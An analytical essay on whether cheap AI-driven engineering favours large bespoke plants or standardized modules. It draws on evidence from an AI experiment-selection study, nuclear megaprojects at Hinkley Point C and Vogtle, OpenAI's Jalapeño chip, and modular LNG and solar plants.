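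Some measurements do exist for AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments. It used eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, and gave each participant up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. The participant described an experiment, a separate AI agent carried it out and reported the result, and the participant chose the next one. Using the same agent for everyone separated skill in choosing experiments from skill in programming.

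The comparison group was strong because Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts from organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had at least two attempt each task, and kept only the best attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as these best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which roughly means it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This supports the idea that each better model brings a new one-time gain when it takes over.

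TasteVal covers AI research and includes no plants or other physical products. Its experiments give clean feedback quickly, usually with under 10 minutes of scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. A small unit on a test bench is more like the original tasks than a power plant is, because a plant's output also depends on weather, maintenance and its operators.

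The transcripts suggest that AI is also weak at telling real improvements from chance. The best human participants measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest AI models, rarely repeated an experiment to check. Makers of small units can compensate by testing a hundred copies, but at a single large plant, AI would have to judge from one example whether a change had helped.

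On the other hand, large plants give AI much more time to think between trials. When Jaffe and Sherburn required one model to keep reasoning while its experiments ran, its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, though the uncertainty range included no gain. The model often wrote numerical predictions before seeing the results. During six years of construction, an AI system could prepare far more detailed predictions and decide which sensors would test them.

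AI could skip some trials if it could predict their results well enough. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score would stay the same and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. AI therefore still learns a good deal from running experiments, even computer experiments with fast feedback.

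Learning more per trial also does not by itself favor either kind of product. If AI halved the number of cycles needed for a given improvement, the small unit and the large plant would both take half as long to achieve it. Going from four cycles to two would save 14 years for a plant with 7-year cycles and 4 months for a unit with 2-month cycles. The small unit would still complete 42 cycles for each one the large plant completes.

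## What would cheap engineering do for large one-off plants?

Large plants usually cost less per unit of capacity than small ones, and a bespoke plant can suit its site better than a copy. But engineers compare only a few layouts, and owners often start construction with unfinished drawings. Cheap engineering could let engineers compare more layouts and finish the drawings before construction starts. The benefit would depend on how much of the trouble with past megaprojects came from their design.

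### Economies of scale

Engineers often estimate the cost of a larger plant with a scaling rule:

cost₂ = cost₁ × (capacity₂ / capacity₁)^0.6

Doubling a plant's capacity multiplies its cost by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, so each unit of capacity costs 24% less. A plant with ten times the capacity costs about four times as much, or 60% less per unit. The same exponent gives the 62% higher cost per kilowatt of a 300-megawatt reactor compared with a 1-gigawatt one.

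Part of the reason is geometry. A tank that is twice as large in every direction holds eight times as much, but needs only four times as much steel if its walls are the same thickness. Other items, such as a control room, hardly grow with the plant. The exponent varies between types of equipment, and the rule fails when a vessel would be too large to make or transport, so the owner has to buy two.

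None of these savings depends on the cost of design. Suppose a plant costs $20 million to design and $180 million to equip and build, and a plant of twice the capacity costs no more to design. Doubling the capacity then lowers the total cost per unit of capacity by 27%, and still by 24% if design is free.

Power Magazine reports that Westinghouse canceled its AP600 reactor in favor of the larger AP1000 for this reason. The magazine adds that small nuclear plants also lose economies of scale in operation because they need a large staff. Under the rule, going from 600 to 1,100 megawatts should cut construction cost per kilowatt by about 22%. But an overrun can easily cancel such a saving. A plant twice as large as the alternative loses its advantage if it goes 32% over budget and the smaller one does not.

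### Searching for a better layout

Engineers usually design a bespoke plant in one pass. In Latitude Media's *Can AI revolutionize EPC*, Modon says they freeze early decisions because engineering is too expensive to repeat, and so miss better designs that would have required a different start. *Our Investment in Unlimited Industries*, a post by MCJ, one of the company's investors, puts the usual number of options at three to five. Cheap engineering would let the owner of a single plant search much longer for a better design, as a manufacturer that expects to sell a thousand copies can already afford to do.

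The most striking claim for such a search comes from Unlimited, which says its AI cut one project's projected capital cost by more than half. The company's press release, reprinted in Venture Capital Access Online's *Unlimited Industries raises $12M to build the AI construction company* (2025), does not name the project. Because the cost was projected, the company was comparing two estimates rather than the bills for two plants.

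Fink (2025), in *Unlimited Industries’ AI-Powered Construction Raises $12 Million Seed Round*, calls the work a redesign, so the customer may already have had a design. We don't know how far engineers had developed it, which matters because concept-stage estimates are so imprecise. At the time, Unlimited had seven employees and a handful of live projects, none of which it had finished building.

A wide search also tends to make the winning design look cheaper than it is. Suppose 10,000 layouts would each cost $100 million, but their estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10%. The lowest estimate would be about $61 million, and an AI that chose that layout would report a false saving of 39%. The table compares this false saving with the real saving from searching layouts whose true costs vary by 5%.

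| Layouts compared | Real saving if true costs vary by 5% and estimates are perfect | False saving if true costs are equal and estimates err by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 13% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 19% | 39% |

The false saving would be smaller in practice because many errors affect every layout equally. If the AI assumes too low a price for steel, for example, all its estimates will be too low. Owners can also have someone else re-estimate the winning design. The real saving grows slowly as the AI tries more layouts, and the first 100 capture about two-thirds of what 10,000 would. Halving the capital cost therefore seems more likely to come from replacing a poor original design, using a different technology or changing what the plant has to do than from rearranging the same equipment.

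### Fitting the site and finishing the drawings

Engineers can also fit a bespoke plant to its ground, climate and raw material. At Thacker Pass, a $2.23 billion lithium project in Nevada, they must design the process around the local clay. Owners of large plants already pay for much of this work, because a 3% saving on a $5 billion plant is $150 million. Cheap design would mainly let them tailor smaller details.

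Tailoring a plant to its site also requires good data about the site. Forsyth and colleagues describe a dispute at Vogtle, a nuclear plant in Georgia, where contractors billed an extra $58 million for excavation, saying the owners had given them incorrect and incomplete information about the ground. More boreholes might have done more to prevent that dispute than faster engineering would have.

Cheap engineering could make a larger difference by letting owners finish the drawings before construction starts. Construction Owners' *Thacker Pass Hits 93% Design* (2026) reports that detailed engineering at Thacker Pass was 93% complete in March 2026, when construction was already well under way. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation calls it common practice to start construction before the design is complete on projects as large as a nuclear plant (*EPR Being Built at Hinkley Point C*, 2024).

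Modon attributes the practice to how owners pay for engineering. They have to fund the early work from their own development budget, while lenders finance the engineering that follows the decision to build. Suppose a $5 billion plant needs $500 million of engineering, and the owner completes 30% of it, or $150 million, before borrowing. If AI made engineering 80% cheaper, the complete design would cost $100 million. The contractor would also have a full list of materials, and could order them or fix their prices on the day it agreed on a price for the plant.

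Forsyth and colleagues' model of a badly run reactor project gives a rough upper limit on the benefit of cheap engineering. In the model, the design and management team and the rework from an incomplete design together cause 63% of the cost overrun, but only 41% of the 26-month delay. Equipment suppliers cause another 40% of the delay.

Engineers have to keep thousands of documents consistent. If one pipe moves, it may run into a cable tray that another team has drawn. AI could recheck the whole plant after every change and find such clashes before construction crews do. It could also trace the indirect effects of a change, which can spread far through the design.

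### Design changes at Hinkley Point C

Hinkley Point C, under construction in southwest England, will have two EPRs, the same French reactor design as Flamanville 3. In January 2024 the developer, an EDF subsidiary, said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Its managing director, Stuart Crooks, also mentioned inflation, shortages of labor and materials, and the need to train workers and suppliers, according to Construction Enquirer's *Hinkley C up to 3 years late and cost to soar* (2024).

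*ONR's Regulatory influence on the EPR Design in the UK* (ONR, 2024) examines the 7,000 changes. ONR believes about 5,000 came during basic design, between 2014 and 2018, and the other 2,000 during detailed design in 2019. Only 7% of the later group, or about 140 changes, had a significant effect on safety, cost or schedule. Many of the rest probably affected little more than documents.

Crews started pouring the base of the first reactor in December 2018, so engineers made most of the design changes before the main construction began. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of rework, because these changes could make the plant more expensive than the early estimates without anyone tearing out finished work.

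One of the most important changes shows why constant checking would help. Regulators in Britain, Finland and France objected that the EPR's control and safety systems were too closely connected and too similar. In the British design, all these systems used software from related sources, so the same bug could disable more than one. Hinkley's designers added a backup that uses no software. The protection system grew from 18 cabinets to 36, which gave off more heat and needed more ventilation, and two buildings gained an extra floor. ONR accepts that the changes took more effort than the designers had expected. AI might have traced these effects in days, but the plant would still have needed the extra cabinets, ventilation and floors.

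Regulation explains only part of the extra concrete. The developer told ONR that the main construction contract needed about 21% more concrete than estimated in 2010. ONR puts the share from regulatory changes to buildings at less than 5% and attributes the rest to causes such as different ground conditions, extra buildings for the site, and lessons from other EPRs. Much of the increase thus came from fitting a French design to an English site, which the early estimate had not fully accounted for.

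ONR had an interest in playing down its own role, and it could not get a breakdown of the 5,000 earlier changes or confirm that the comparison with Flamanville was like for like. The exact split between regulation and other causes is therefore uncertain.

The latest delay has a different cause. IET's *Hinkley Point C faces further delays as costs continue to mount* reports that the first reactor will not generate electricity until 2030 at the earliest, and that EDF blames low productivity in installing pipes, cables and other systems. The detailed design was already complete by then, according to a statement by the managing director quoted in *Why Britain can't build Nuclear Power Plants*, a thread on an engineering forum.

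### Design and management at Vogtle

Unfinished design caused bigger problems at Vogtle, where Georgia Power and its partners added two AP1000 reactors, Units 3 and 4. According to a summary by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, a US Department of Energy report found that the root causes of the overruns included an incomplete design, a design that was hard to build, a schedule with too little detail, poor quality assurance and a shortage of experienced workers.

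Several of these causes combined at a Louisiana factory that made large sections of the plant, called modules. E&E News' *Southern's path to 'first' new reactor filled with pitfalls* reports that frequent design changes and the factory's poor workmanship caused rework and delays. The same factory supplied V.C. Summer, two AP1000s in South Carolina that the owners abandoned. ENR's *Project Undeliverable* says Westinghouse never finished that design, and that the factory shipped important modules only partially built. Better drawings would have helped, but the factory was also new and had never made such modules.

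Westinghouse had agreed to a fixed price for Vogtle and went bankrupt in March 2017. Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, then took over management. Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), written for staff of the state utility regulator, puts the cost expected at the time of the takeover at $17.1 billion before financing, roughly 50% more than under Westinghouse. It attributes about $4 billion of later cost growth to imprudent management. The monitors say the new managers kept using a schedule they could never meet, overstated their progress, and postponed planned work so they could report starting the next milestone.

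*Direct Testimony of Joseph A. Miller Jr. and Michael Skaggs*, given on behalf of Georgia Power, reached the opposite conclusion, that the management was reasonable. Miller and Skaggs pointed to the bankruptcy, the COVID-19 pandemic and the difficulty of a first-of-a-kind project. They defended the tight schedule partly because each month saved was worth $90 million to $100 million. The two sides were arguing over how much customers should pay, so both had reasons to present the evidence selectively. The monitors' report also concentrates on the period after the bankruptcy, so it leaves out the earlier design problems.

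Judging by the figures, Vogtle's cost rose from about $11 billion to $21 billion before financing. By the 0.6 rule, an overrun of that size cancels the savings from building a plant more than four times as large, if the smaller plant stays on budget.

Some of the expensive work had little to do with drawings. In 2020 and 2021, crews needed about 30% to 40% more hours than planned for the work they completed. Contractors also fell behind on the records that prove each part meets the safety rules. One state monitor estimated that this backlog added several months and about $500 million, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. *Recent QA Experience from Vogtle* (2024), published by NRIC, a US government center for new reactors, explains that late records can force crews to repeat or recheck their work. Sometimes later construction has blocked access to the work, so crews can't do either.

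The table gives a rough judgment of which problems a complete design would have prevented.

| Problem at Vogtle | Would a complete, well-checked design have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Drawings that changed or were hard to build from | Mostly |
| Poor workmanship at the module factory | Partly; workers would have had stable drawings, but still lacked experience |
| Unrealistic schedule | Partly; managers would have known how much work remained |
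| Westinghouse's bankruptcy | Possibly; the company could have set a more realistic price |
| Missing inspection records | No, though AI could have tracked them |
| COVID-19 | No |

### Untested designs and late changes

A complete design can still contain faults nobody has seen before. At Hinkley, designers replaced most of the fibrous insulation around the reactor with metal, because loose fibers could block the cooling system after an accident. The metal took up more space, so they had to rearrange nearby equipment. Test data from Flamanville no longer applied to the pumps, which needed new tests. About seven years passed between the end of the regulator's initial assessment and the formal request for the change. AI could have shortened the redesign, but engineers would still have had to test the pumps.

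AI that learns from past projects has a similar limit. nPlan has trained a model on more than 750,000 construction schedules to predict delays, and the planned Sizewell C nuclear project in England is using it. *The New Nuclear Delivery Model*, a paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, argues that such models are best at predicting familiar failures and worst at predicting those specific to a new design. A bespoke plant has more design-specific failures, and its owner bears the full cost of finding them. Some of that work at Hinkley will help later plants, since EDF has adopted metal insulation for the EPR2, but only because EDF plans to build more reactors.

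Cheap redesign could also tempt owners to make more changes after construction starts. Suppose a change costs $1 million to redesign and $3 million to carry out on site. An owner who counts only those costs will approve it if it is worth more than $4 million. If redesign were free, that threshold would drop to $3 million. But if the change also delays other crews at a cost of $5 million, an owner who approves it for a benefit of $3.5 million loses $4.5 million.

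Modon welcomes changes. He told Fink, "We do changes all the time," and argued that customers should not pay extra when a contractor learns something. Because Unlimited charges fixed prices, it has a reason to consider the cost of disruption. Before construction, frequent changes are mostly harmless and are the purpose of a wide search. Once construction starts, each change can affect parts of the plant already built.

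Changes to a nuclear plant may also need the regulator's approval. NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* counts 195 requests to amend the licenses for Vogtle's two AP1000 reactors, even though the design was already certified. If cheap redesign led to more such requests, reviews could take longer.

Owners can control late changes by freezing each area's design before work begins there, with exceptions only for safety problems and serious errors. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) reports that inspectors gave a green rating in June 2026 to the developer's procedures for tracking changes during installation. The rating suggests that a project can manage late changes, but not that it can make them cheaply. There is no data yet on whether owners with AI design tools make more or fewer changes during construction.

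### Building something for the first time

Crews that have never built a plant before tend to work slowly, even with good drawings. At Hinkley, the managing director said work on the second reactor was going 20% to 30% faster than on the first, which has the same design. At Vogtle, American regulators spent about 34,400 hours on direct inspection of Unit 3 and 44% fewer, about 19,100, on Unit 4.

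Chinese AP1000s show a larger difference. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared China's first four AP1000s with a later series of the same reactor and its Chinese variants. The first four took almost as long to build as Vogtle. The later series reached its construction milestones in 48% less time on average, and the variance in those times fell by 60%.

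These comparisons do not separate the effects of practice from those of a finished design. Builders of the second Chinese series had more experienced crews and suppliers, but they also started with drawings corrected during earlier projects. If most of the improvement came from better drawings, AI could give much of it to a bespoke plant, though the plant would still miss any gains from practice. The low productivity at Hinkley after the design was complete suggests that practice matters a good deal, although a shortage of skilled workers could also explain it.

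Building the same design repeatedly could cut the cost per kilowatt more than building a larger plant. In a moderate scenario for future American AP1000s, Spangler and colleagues project that the cost will fall 38%, from $10,000 per kilowatt for the second two-unit plant to $6,200 for the fourth. Under the scaling rule, doubling a plant's capacity cuts the cost per kilowatt by 24%. Spangler and colleagues describe their projections as preliminary and academic, and the savings depend on builders applying the lessons of each plant to the next without long gaps between projects.

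Owners can build large plants and still gain practice by repeating a design, as with the AP1000. An owner could use cheap engineering to complete and check one large design thoroughly, then build it several times, unless a copy would not work, as with a dam, or would suit the site very badly.

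## Can tailored designs be built from standard parts and processes?

Owners who repeat one large design all get the same plant. They can instead vary the design but keep the parts, the connections between them or the production line the same. When tools and experience belong to the production line, a new design adds little cost apart from the design labor, which AI makes cheaper. Computer chips are the best example, because one factory can make many different chips.

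### How one factory makes many chips

A chip factory builds each chip in layers on a disc of silicon. Machines use light to print the pattern of each layer from a plate called a *mask*. Each chip design needs its own set of masks, but the machines and most of the steps stay the same. A *foundry*, such as Taiwan's TSMC, makes chips that other companies designed.

Designers also reuse a lot of earlier work. They build most of the logic from *standard cells*, which are small circuits already tested on the foundry's process, and license larger blocks such as processor cores. The foundry publishes rules for the width and spacing of wires, and software checks the finished layout against them. Designers then send the layout files to the foundry for manufacturing, a step called *tape-out*.

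Much of a foundry's experience carries over from one design to the next. Many early chips on a new process have defects, and later customers benefit from the fixes even if they bring a new design. Irwin and Klenow found weak carry-over between generations of memory chips, but a new generation usually came with a new process as well as a new design.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, combines a new design with many standard parts. It is for *inference*, which means running trained AI models. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the chip's main parts.

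| Part of the system | Custom or standard? |
|---|---|
| Processor cores and the network between them | Custom |
| Manufacturing process | TSMC's N3P, also used for Nvidia's Rubin chip |
| Memory | HBM4, a type that Nvidia and AMD also use |
| Packaging of processor and memory | CoWoS, also used for Rubin |
| Network switches | Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 |
| Host processors | AMD's EPYC |

### When is a custom chip worth designing?

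Designing an advanced chip typically takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. A single block of a chip can have millions of components to place and connect. Engineers also have to find errors before tape-out, since correcting one afterwards can mean buying new masks and waiting months for new chips. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026) says one round of checks can involve millions of simulations and turn up thousands of issues.

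A buyer can avoid these costs by using a general-purpose chip, whose maker spreads them over many customers. But a custom chip wastes no area or power on features that its task never uses, according to All About Circuits, an electronics publication. The buyer of a custom chip may also avoid part of the chip seller's profit margin.

The custom chip breaks even at a volume of

break-even volume = (design cost + mask and qualification cost) / saving per chip

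The table applies this to an AI chip and to a cheap chip for a household device. The AI chip costs $300 million to design and $50 million for masks and qualification, and saves $5,000 per chip. The device chip uses an older process, costs $20 million to design and $4 million for masks and qualification, and saves $4 per chip. All these figures are assumptions except the rough size of the AI chip's design cost.

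| Chip | Break-even volume now | If design costs 80% less | If design is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | 70,000 | 22,000 | 10,000 |
| Device chip | 6 million | 2 million | 1 million |

Cheap design greatly lowers the threshold in both cases, but even if design were free, the buyer of the AI chip would still need 10,000 chips to reach it. Companies can make small batches by sharing a set of masks among several designs, but each wafer then yields fewer chips of each design.

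OpenAI's needs are far above the threshold. OpenAI (2025) announced a plan with the chip company Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom AI chips by the end of 2029. Going by Shan and colleagues, a Jalapeño rack and its host rack use roughly 160 kilowatts for 128 chips, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would power about 8 million chips. Even if OpenAI split them among four designs costing $300 million each, design would add only $150 to the cost of each chip. OpenAI therefore had good reason to design its own chip even without help from AI.

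### What AI did for Jalapeño

The time it took to design OpenAI's Jalapeño chip depends on when the count starts. OpenAI (2026) says initial design to tape-out took nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. In *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip* (Lorica, 2026), an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, the interviewer says he has heard nine, 16 and 19 months. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut typical development timelines in half.

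OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says AI explored ways to implement the chip's design, shortened the measuring and checking cycles, and improved the arithmetic circuits. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI credits AI with making the circuits that multiply matrices 10% smaller and another group of arithmetic circuits 8% smaller. If these circuits filled half the chip, the whole chip could shrink by 4% to 5%. OpenAI instead used the saved space to add more computing power.

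In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman says human designers could have found all the optimizations behind the circuit savings. They were already on the experts' lists, he says, but reaching them would have taken another month.

People still did much of the work. OpenAI's engineers chose the architecture, Broadcom turned it into a design that a foundry could make, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the circuit boards and racks. Shan and colleagues also credit heavy spending, a skilled team and pragmatic decisions. Shilov (2026) notes in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that the companies disclosed few details. We can't tell how many months AI saved without a similar project that did not use AI for comparison.

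### From tape-out to mass production

Faster design shortens only the part of the schedule before tape-out. The dates below come from OpenAI and from Shan and colleagues, except two derived from their figures.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| About February 2025 | The nine-month design period starts (inferred) |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers start testing samples (inferred) |
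| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes its first results |
| End of 2026 | First planned deployment |
| 2027 | Production increases, with most output late in the year |

It takes about 22 months to go from initial design to first deployment, including nine months of design. If OpenAI halved a design phase that would have taken 18 months, it shortened the total by 29%, from 31 months to 22. Instant design would reduce it to 13 months.

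Nvidia's Rubin also shows that a chip needs more work after tape-out before it becomes a product. Rubin taped out only a month before Jalapeño, but Shan and colleagues report that Rubin systems were starting to ship in August 2026, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. Nvidia may have gained time from its production experience or from placing larger orders earlier. It would keep either advantage even if AI made design free.

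The first samples also helped OpenAI improve the chip. A revised version, already in production at the foundry in August, is expected to do about 25% more work per watt. OpenAI could do a lot of testing in a simulator that predicted measured performance to within 5%, but engineers still found improvements after tape-out.

### How specialized should the chip be?

Jalapeño is a custom chip, but Shan and colleagues call it a general chip for inference, and OpenAI tested it on three open models, including two from other companies. OpenAI could have specialized further by using different chips for the two main stages of inference. The system processes the user's prompt in the first stage, called *prefill*, and generates the answer in the second, called *decode*. Prefill needs more computation and decode needs faster access to memory, so each could benefit from its own design.

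OpenAI instead uses one pool of identical chips for both stages, because the share of work in each keeps changing. Suppose a company has 100 general chips and the work is split evenly between the stages. If it replaces them with 50 chips for each stage that are 20% faster at their own task, output rises by 20%. But if prefill grows to 60% of the work, the prefill chips become the bottleneck and output is no higher than with the general chips. At 70%, it is 14% lower. Cheap design would lower the cost of developing the two kinds of chip, but some of them would still sit idle whenever the split changed. Owners of industrial plants face the same problem if their raw materials or products change often.

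The test results show how quickly a general-purpose competitor can catch up. OpenAI found that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Shan and colleagues consider the newer Rubin a fairer comparison and estimate that it produces almost the same amount of text per dollar as Jalapeño. But the Rubin figures include a technique for speeding up text generation that OpenAI had not yet added to Jalapeño, so Jalapeño may pull ahead. OpenAI supplied the measurements, although Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests. The tests did not include the long, multi-step tasks that AI agents perform.

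Some of Jalapeño's cost advantage also comes from Broadcom's lower profit margin. OpenAI would get that saving even if the chip suited its work no better than Nvidia's chips do.

Software has been another obstacle to custom chips, because programs written for one chip may run badly on another. AI seems to be quickly making this less of a problem. OpenAI used its models to get the three open models running well on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. This makes it easier to introduce a new chip, but AI can also write better code for general-purpose chips, which reduces the need for custom ones.

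### Will custom chips become common?

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who founded Ricursive Intelligence, expect AI to make custom chips widely available. They previously led work on AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges the blocks of a chip. According to Sequoia Capital, AlphaChip cut this task from months to hours and helped design four generations of Google's AI chips.

Foundries let chip companies operate without a factory. Ricursive wants to go further and make companies "designless", so that they can order a custom chip without employing hundreds or thousands of designers. Besides AI inference, Goldie suggested using custom chips in hearing aids, augmented-reality glasses and space. In such products, a chip that uses less power might do something no general-purpose chip can, which could be worth much more than a saving on the purchase price.

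Mirhoseini limited the forecast to work done "at sufficient scale", which fits the break-even calculation. Ricursive's founders are also selling the service they predict people will want. Researchers outside Google have disputed how much better AlphaChip's layouts were than those from conventional software.

AlphaChip's history suggests that trust may spread more slowly than the technology. Google's chip team made an engineer or a small group responsible for each block and any mistakes in it. Goldie said the AlphaChip team showed these engineers new results every week for about two years. The engineers would choose an AI layout only if it was better than their own by every measure. AI laid out more of the chip with each generation, but a company with no designers of its own would have nobody to judge the layouts, so it would have to rely on Ricursive to check the design and pay for any mistakes.

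Established companies are also automating more of the chip-design process. Synopsys, one of the two main suppliers of chip-design software, has introduced Autopilot, which has seven specialized AI agents that can work with a customer's own models and data (Downing 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Synopsys planned to make it generally available by the end of 2026, so it is too new to have affected the number of chips on the market. In November, OpenAI reported that it had used its models to improve chip designs with AMD and to optimize processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard. AMD uses AI to group similar errors and to help signals arrive on time, but keeps its usual checks and human oversight.

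More large companies are designing AI chips. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and says Anthropic is looking to build its own. But demand for AI computing has also grown, so a rising number of designs would not by itself show that AI design tools had caused the increase. Google was already using its own AI chips before work on AlphaChip began in 2018.

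The size of the orders could help separate the two causes. Growing demand would mainly add custom chips for companies that need hundreds of thousands of them. Cheaper design would add chips with small production runs, because design is a larger part of their cost. The companies Axios names are all very large buyers, which points to demand as the main cause so far. Even very large buyers may not succeed. Shan and colleagues say that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer than OpenAI without establishing successful programs.

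### Plants have no foundry

No single production line can make every part of a chemical works or power station. Crews pour concrete and weld steel on site, while suppliers use different tools to make pumps, vessels and cables. The files sent to a chip foundry fully specify the chip, but plant drawings leave many decisions to the crew. A foundry's design rules also hold for every customer because it works in controlled conditions, whereas plant engineers have to deal with the local ground, climate and building code.

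Some suppliers work a little like chip foundries. A pipe shop can cut and weld sections of many shapes from digital drawings, and a steel shop can do the same with beams. Because the same machines and skills work for many designs, cheap design could give each plant its own pipework without making the shop much less efficient. The crew on site would still have to fit unfamiliar sections together. Robots that could handle many kinds of construction work would make plants more like chips, since the same robots could build from different drawings on each site.

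For now, a better way to combine variety with repetition in plants is to arrange standard units differently on each site. This works well for solar farms. Closer rows fit more panels onto the land but cast more shade on each other, so engineers choose the spacing to balance the two. They also have to avoid steep or wet ground and keep cables short. None of these choices changes the panel or the factory that makes it.

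Suppose a 100-megawatt solar farm costs $100 million, and a tailored layout costs $1 million more to design than a standard one. The tailored layout pays for itself if it adds 1% to the farm's value, or 0.2% if design becomes 80% cheaper. For a 5-megawatt farm that costs $5 million, with a tailored layout that costs $200,000 more to design, the threshold falls from 4% to 0.8%. Cheaper design therefore helps small farms and other small tailored plants more than large ones.

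These thresholds are low because, in the terms of the variety model, a new layout has almost no tooling cost and nearly full carry-over. Crews can often build a large farm in about a year, but in the United States the wait for a grid connection is often longer, so a faster layout may not bring the farm into operation much sooner.

### Calcasieu Pass

Calcasieu Pass, in Louisiana, applies the same idea to a more complex plant. It makes liquefied natural gas, or LNG, by cooling natural gas to about −162°C. Developers have usually built a few large cooling units, called trains, on site. Venture Global, the plant's owner, instead installed 18 small trains that Baker Hughes, an energy equipment company, made in a factory in Italy. Each can produce about 0.6 million tonnes of LNG a year.

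Small trains lose economies of scale. Under the capacity scaling rule, a train with an eighth of the capacity costs about 2.3 times as much per tonne. Factory production and faster construction have to make up the difference.

Calcasieu Pass produced its first LNG in January 2022, 29 months after Venture Global committed to the project in August 2019. Large LNG plants have more often taken three and a half to five years. But the plant did not start full commercial operation until April 2025, more than three years later. Venture Global blamed faults in the plant's own power station, including leaks in equipment that recovers heat from the gas turbines. The factory-made trains could not run as intended without reliable power, so a problem in one shared system affected all of them. On a solar farm, by contrast, a failed inverter usually stops only the panels connected to it.

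Technical problems may not fully explain the length of this start-up period. During those years, Venture Global sold LNG at market prices, which were often much higher than its long-term contract prices. Several customers argued that the plant was already working and that the company was withholding their gas. Arbitrators ruled for Venture Global in a case brought by Shell and against it in one brought by BP.

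Venture Global installed 36 trains of the same type at its next plant, Plaquemines. The plant began producing about 31 months after the company committed to the project, but only the first few trains were running by then. Crews were still installing and starting up the others during 2025, so building the full plant takes longer than 31 months.

### The case for modular megaprojects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who has studied megaprojects for more than 30 years, argues that their builders should copy this approach. Acquisition Talk's *Flyvbjerg forcefully explains why megaprojects should be more modular* quotes his *Harvard Business Review* article. He found that projects tend to succeed when builders can repeat modules and iterate quickly, and tend to run into trouble when their parts are one-off and tightly connected. His examples of success include Tesla's gigafactory, the Madrid metro, wind farms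 and Planet Labs' satellites.

Flyvbjerg's main example of failure is Monju, a Japanese reactor whose builders did everything once. He says they experienced "negative learning", meaning that the more they learned, the more obstacles and extra work they found. AI might have found some of those obstacles before construction, but the team would still have had no second reactor where it could apply what it learned on site.

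Flyvbjerg also points out that a 95% complete reactor is useless, whereas modules can start working one at a time. Suppose a plant of ten modules takes 30 months to build, with one module starting every three months. By the end, the modules have produced as much as the full plant would in 13.5 months, while a single large plant that took as long to build would have produced nothing. Cheap design does not change this difference, but the modules can only start early if the roads, power and pipes they share are ready.

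Modular builders can also decide later how much capacity they need. Flyvbjerg criticizes fixing a megaproject's size many years before it opens. Cheap redesign would let the owner of a large plant change its size later too, but only until foundation work starts.

Flyvbjerg's examples do not prove that modularity caused the success. Wind farms and satellites differ from reactors in complexity and safety rules as well as in repetition, so the comparison is as hard to interpret as the studies of unit size. Flyvbjerg accepts that bridges and power plants may never be completely modular, but he thinks their builders can still use more standard modules and proven technology.

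### The cost of fixed interfaces

An *interface* is the place where one part connects to another, such as a pipe joint with a set diameter and pressure. If the interface stays fixed, engineers can improve a module without redesigning the ones it connects to. Fixed interfaces also make AI-generated designs easier to check, but they add costs.

One of these costs is excess capacity, because a buyer can't order half a module. When needs vary from site to site, the average buyer ends up with about half a module more than necessary. Smaller modules reduce the waste but require more connections to install and maintain.

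Suppose a site needs 130 units of capacity. Each unit costs $1 million, and connecting a module costs $3 million whatever its size.

| Module size | Modules needed | Capacity bought | Cost with connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 13 | 130 | $169 million |
| 25 units | 6 | 150 | $168 million |
| 50 units | 3 | 150 | $159 million |
| 100 units | 2 | 200 | $206 million |

The best module size for this site is 50 units. A bespoke plant with exactly 130 units and one connection would cost $133 million before design. With a $20 million design, the total is $153 million, which the modular plant matches if factory production makes the modules 4% cheaper. If design is free, the modules have to be 17% cheaper. Cheaper design therefore means that factory production has to save more for the modular plant to compete, though a factory that makes hundreds of modules may well save more than 17%.

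Fixed interfaces also prevent improvements that cross the boundary between modules. In a bespoke chemical plant, engineers might use waste heat from one process to warm the material entering another. If each process comes in its own standard module, the heat may be at the wrong temperature or on the wrong side of the plant. Each module also has to handle the harshest conditions any buyer might have, so most buyers pay for strength or cooling they don't use.

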